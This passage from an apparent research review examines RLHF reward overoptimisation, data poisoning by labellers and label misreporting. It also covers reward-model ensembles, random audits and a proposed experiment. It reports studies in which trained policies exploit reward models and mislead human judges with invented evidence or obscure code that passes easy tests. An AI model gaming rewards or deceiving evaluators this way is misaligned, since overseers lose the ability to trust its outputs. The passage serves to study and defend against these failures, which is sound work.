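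Systematic errors can make them worse. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain an invented statistic, labellers mistake these statistics for expertise, and the reward model has learned to give such answers its highest scores. Someone who reads ten random answers will probably see nothing wrong. But if the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

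| Answers to choose from | Chance of keeping an invented statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

More labels from the same people wouldn't help, because they would approve of the invented statistics every time. Training the policy makes high-scoring answers more common, so it has a similar effect to choosing from more answers.

### Who gains from wrong labels?

Exploitation doesn't need a culprit. In the example above, the policy drifts towards invented statistics simply because training rewards them.

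People who supply the examples can also profit from exploiting the selection rule. If a company pays a vendor for each example the rule picks, and the rule favours examples the model is uncertain about, the vendor may earn more from confusing examples than from useful ones.

Labellers may care about the result too. Someone who wants a chatbot to be blunter than most people like can mark every polite answer as worse, including the good ones. Suppliers and labellers could also corrupt the training data to cause harm, which is known as data poisoning.

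### How selection concentrates influence

Here, an example is harmful if the labeller mislabels it in a way that training or a person can exploit. Suppose a share f of a pool of N examples is harmful, and the selection rule is k times as likely to pick a harmful example as an ordinary one.

1. If the rule picks each ordinary example with probability q, it picks each harmful one with probability kq.
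2. On average, it picks kq × fN harmful examples and q × (1 − f)N ordinary ones.
3. Dividing the harmful picks by all picks cancels q and N:

harmful share of the labels = kf / (kf + 1 − f).

If 1% of the pool is harmful and k is 20, harmful examples make up 0.2/1.19, or about 17%, of the labels. The share is about 5% at k = 5 and about half at k = 100. Values of k this high are plausible when the selection rule is a poor match for the pool. In the earlier pool of photographs and solid-colour images, margin selection picked only solid-colour images until they ran out.

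A rule ensemble can dilute this effect. If five rules each fill a fifth of the batch and only one favours harmful examples, with k = 20, the harmful share is about 4% instead of 17%. If an example needs votes from three of the five rules, no single rule can get a harmful example into the batch by itself. That protection fails if three of the rules measure the same kind of uncertainty.

REFINE is more vulnerable to exploitation because it keeps every example that any rule selects. Its proof assumes that every rule favours valuable examples, which isn't true of a rule that someone has learned to exploit.

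The same concentration is useful if the labeller is reliable. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a serious flaw. A careful expert who checks 100 random answers will find one on average. If a selection rule makes flawed answers 20 times as likely to be picked, the expert will find about 17. A project could therefore send ordinary comparisons to its usual labellers and suspicious ones to the expert. The difficulty is finding a signal that picks out the errors the usual labellers miss.

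### How far can training go before quality falls?

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treating its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons without error, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded the true reward.

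They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For choosing the best of n answers, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two formulas fitted the results:

best of n: true reward = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β ln d).

Here α mainly sets the initial gain, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best of n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that, d = α/β, while the smaller model's score may still be rising.

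Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A small project's reward model may therefore be too weak to optimise against.

How much do extra comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse an idealised case in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, they prove that

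gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The limit also suggests how far to train, because there is little to gain once K exceeds the logarithm. With p = 1, that point moves from a KL of about 7 to about 13.

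Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained reward models with up to four billion parameters. The best true reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly. Growth was still slow when random errors flipped about a third of the labels.

Those errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the experiment covers noise but not a shared bias. The theory also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave active selection to future work.

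Overoptimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The policies in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that kept high win rates while giving irrelevant answers may be another example.

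Fresh labels should help if the reward model is the problem. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × ln k to the true reward, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Fresh labels can't correct the labeller's own mistakes, though. In these experiments the labeller was right by definition. If people overrate the new answers too, each new reward model will learn the same error.

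### Training can make people worse judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study.

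The researchers then asked 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs, without saying whether the output came from before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs as correct, counting only cases that both versions of the model got wrong:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
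| Questions, rewarded by general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded by two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The question-answering model became better at defending wrong answers with invented evidence and consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tried. The students checking these programs spent slightly more time on them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

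When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The judges had three minutes to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in that time. They already misjudged more than 40% of answers before training. More time or better tools might reduce the effect considerably, but the labellers who produce training data often work quickly too.

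The study also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. The detector had been nearly perfect at finding flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained a model to produce, but here it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on planted flaws may therefore not be reliable for choosing which outputs to send to an expert.

### Can a project make honesty pay?

Labellers can misreport even when they know the right answer. Dong and colleagues note earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count when labellers compare every pair equally often. This equivalence gives labellers a way to cheat.

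Suppose three labellers prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If the two who favour B pretend that A is worse than C, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. The reward model would rank B above A, although three of the five labellers prefer A. This example shows that misreporting can work, but not how often real labellers do it.

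With some ways of combining labels, people gain nothing by lying. Suppose five people say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5.2, and the person who wants 8 can raise it to 5.6 by answering 10. The median is 5 whether they answer 8 or 10. They could change it only by answering below 5, which would move it further from 8.

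The median resists misreporting because each person has one ideal point on a single scale and likes results less the further they are from it. Preferences between whole answers rarely have this structure. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more options and no restriction on preferences, a deterministic voting rule that is safe from misreporting and allows any option to win must let one voter decide the outcome. The median also fails if most labellers share a bias or coordinate their answers.

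A project can also pay people to report their confidence honestly, but the payments in the programming study by Wen and colleagues rewarded overstating it. A judgement made with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. One made with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and an unsure answer always earned $2. Someone who was 60% sure would earn $5.80 on average by claiming full confidence, $3.20 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure answers, and they warn against treating the reported confidence as a true probability.

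Under a proper scoring rule, people earn the most, on average, by reporting honestly. For a reported confidence r, a project could pay $9 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the judgement is right and $9 × (1 − r²) if it is wrong. Someone who is 70% sure then earns an average of $7.11 by saying so and $6.30 by claiming certainty. But the project has to know the right answer to calculate the payment, and a bonus of a few dollars won't deter someone with a bigger stake in the result.

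### What ensembles of reward models can and can't catch

An ensemble of reward models can make exploitation harder by penalising answers on which its members disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

- The mean averages them.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest.
- Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the mean minus λ times the variance.

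Here is an example with five reward models and λ = 0.5:

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fools one model | 1.0 | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| B fools none | **1.5** | 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| C fools all five | 0.5 | 2.1, 2, 2, 2, 1.9 | **2.0** | **1.9** | **2.00** |

The mean ranks A above B, and the two conservative methods correct this mistake. But all three methods choose C, the worst answer.

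Coste and colleagues treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward and trained five small models from different random seeds. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the conservative methods showed no overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. Averaging the five models' scores did lead to overoptimisation when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the conservative methods needed only a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

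In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results with human preferences. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about the answers that optimisation produced.

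Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. On a summarisation task, each method selected the best of 64 summaries, which was then compared with one from the starting policy. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. An even larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the comparisons, so these figures may miss errors that it shared with the others.

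Some errors remained even when the ensemble's reward models were pretrained separately. In one preference dataset, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, to answers that all the reward models misjudge in the same way.

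The difference in labels probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which leaves no pattern for a policy to exploit, but human preferences contain many patterns, and every member of an ensemble can learn them.

### Why agreement proves little

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close to the true reward on the starting policy's answers, the gain from training carries over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models can therefore help by bringing the scores closer to the true reward, but it can't remove the error that all the models share.

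Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can reveal. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average score follows the same formula as for selection rules. Apart from differences between the judges' overall levels,

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J.

The error variance of the panel's average and the disagreement among its judges always add up to σ², the error variance of a single judge. With five judges and σ² = 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 raises the error variance of the average from 0.20 to 0.84 and lowers the disagreement from 0.80 to 0.16. So for judges of equal accuracy, a panel that agrees more has a less reliable average.

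Scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds half a point to long answers, the scores look the same as they would if long answers really were half a point better. Disagreement selection and conservative scoring therefore both miss answers that all the judges overrate.

Using different models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one.

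*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on maths problems using the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the average verdict kept rising.

Still, combining several reward models usually works better than relying on one. Afrin and Shihab had reward models pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging five reward models raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over a typical single one, and none of the more elaborate methods clearly beat the plain average. The model that generated the answers was right on only 3% of its attempts, so there were few correct answers to find.

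### A different kind of reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model itself. Their reward is

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …,

where θᵢ is how strongly an answer shows feature i and Φᵢ is how much that feature counts. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero, so features with little support in the data should drop out. The method also learns a probability distribution for each value, which represents the model's uncertainty.

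In a test on pairs where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 with an ordinary reward model and 0.123 with the method's reward model. The method needed no instructions about length. But if most labellers prefer longer answers, that preference has plenty of support in the data, so the method may not remove it.

The evidence that it produces better policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points for two policies over eight benchmarks. But the averages they print for the starting models are lower than the means of the scores they list for those models. Recalculating from those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points.

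Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its starting model. One preferred the first policy's answer in 26 pairs and the starting model's in 21, while the other preferred them in 25 and 10. They rated the rest as ties. This suggests that training helped, but it doesn't show whether the new reward model is better than an ordinary one.

### Random audits and trusted labels

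A random audit can find errors that every judge in the system shares. If a share s of the outputs has a flaw, and the auditor always recognises it, the chance of finding it at least once in n checks is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a flaw appears in 3% of outputs, the chance of finding it at least once in 100 checks is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it appears in 1%, the chance is only 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 checks. An audit can therefore find common flaws with few checks, but a clean result doesn't rule out rare ones.

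The auditor has to be better than the labellers. An auditor who recognises every flawed output has a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects 3% of outputs in 100 checks. If the auditor instead accepts 65% of flawed outputs, as people did in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments after the model was trained, that chance falls to about 65%, and getting back to 95% takes about 285 checks. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can be fooled in the same way. Auditors therefore need more time, access to sources, or tests that the policy hasn't trained against.

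An audit should sample the current policy's outputs, not only the examples that a selection rule picked. Suppose a flaw affects 3% of outputs but no model in the committee detects it, so disagreement selection is only a twentieth as likely to pick a flawed output as a sound one. Flawed outputs then make up about 0.15% of the labelled examples, and checking 100 of those examples has only a 14% chance of finding one. If the rule favours flawed outputs instead, checking the selected examples finds them much faster than checking the policy's outputs. Where possible, a project should sample from both and repeat the audit as the policy changes.

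Audits don't have to take much of the labeling budget. On the earlier example learning curve for random sampling, using 100 of 1,000 labels for audits raises the error from 8.9% to 9.1%. The audit labels should stay out of training, and nobody whose work is being checked should know which examples are in the audit.

A project can use a small set of trusted labels to find flaws, to correct label errors, as CleanRM does, or to stop training once the true quality begins to fall. But each time the project uses the set to choose between models, it risks choosing one that happens to do well on those particular examples, so it needs to save some labels for a final test.

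Proving that a shared error is small takes far more trusted data than finding a common flaw. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee for the answer an ensemble picks and tested it on 80 pairs of maths answers. The estimated error variance was about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was useless. They calculated that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

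A stronger model is a risky substitute for trusted labels, because when it is wrong, the other judges appear to share an error. Two sources with unrelated errors would avoid this problem. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of which was in their ensembles. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models was therefore a poor guide to the quality of open-ended answers, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

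### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines several selection rules with a labeller whose errors a policy can exploit. The closest is a pilot by Afrin and Shihab, who trained policies with DPO on pairs their judges disagreed about. It used three random seeds and was too small to show whether there was a benefit.

A direct test could start with simulated labellers. One would always be right, one would make random errors, and one would favour longer answers. The last two should be wrong equally often at the start, so that any difference between them comes from the pattern of errors and not their number. Each labeller would then judge pairs chosen in four ways:

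- at random
- by disagreement among reward models
- by a Borda count over several unlike rules
- by a union of the same rules' choices

Every version would use the same prompts, label budget and training method, and generate the same number of responses per prompt. A separate accurate labeller would measure the final policy's quality. The researchers should also record how often each method picks pairs that the biased labeller gets wrong, which would give a direct estimate of k. If the rule ensembles beat random sampling when the labeller's errors are random but lose to it when the labeller has the length bias, exploitation would be the likely reason for the loss. Repeating the test with a tenth of the labels reserved for audits would show whether audits detect the problem in time.

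Three runs per version wouldn't be enough. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as they did in some of the image experiments, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability takes about 36 runs of each version. That is feasible with small models. A smaller experiment with human labellers could then test whether the simulated bias resembles the mistakes they make.
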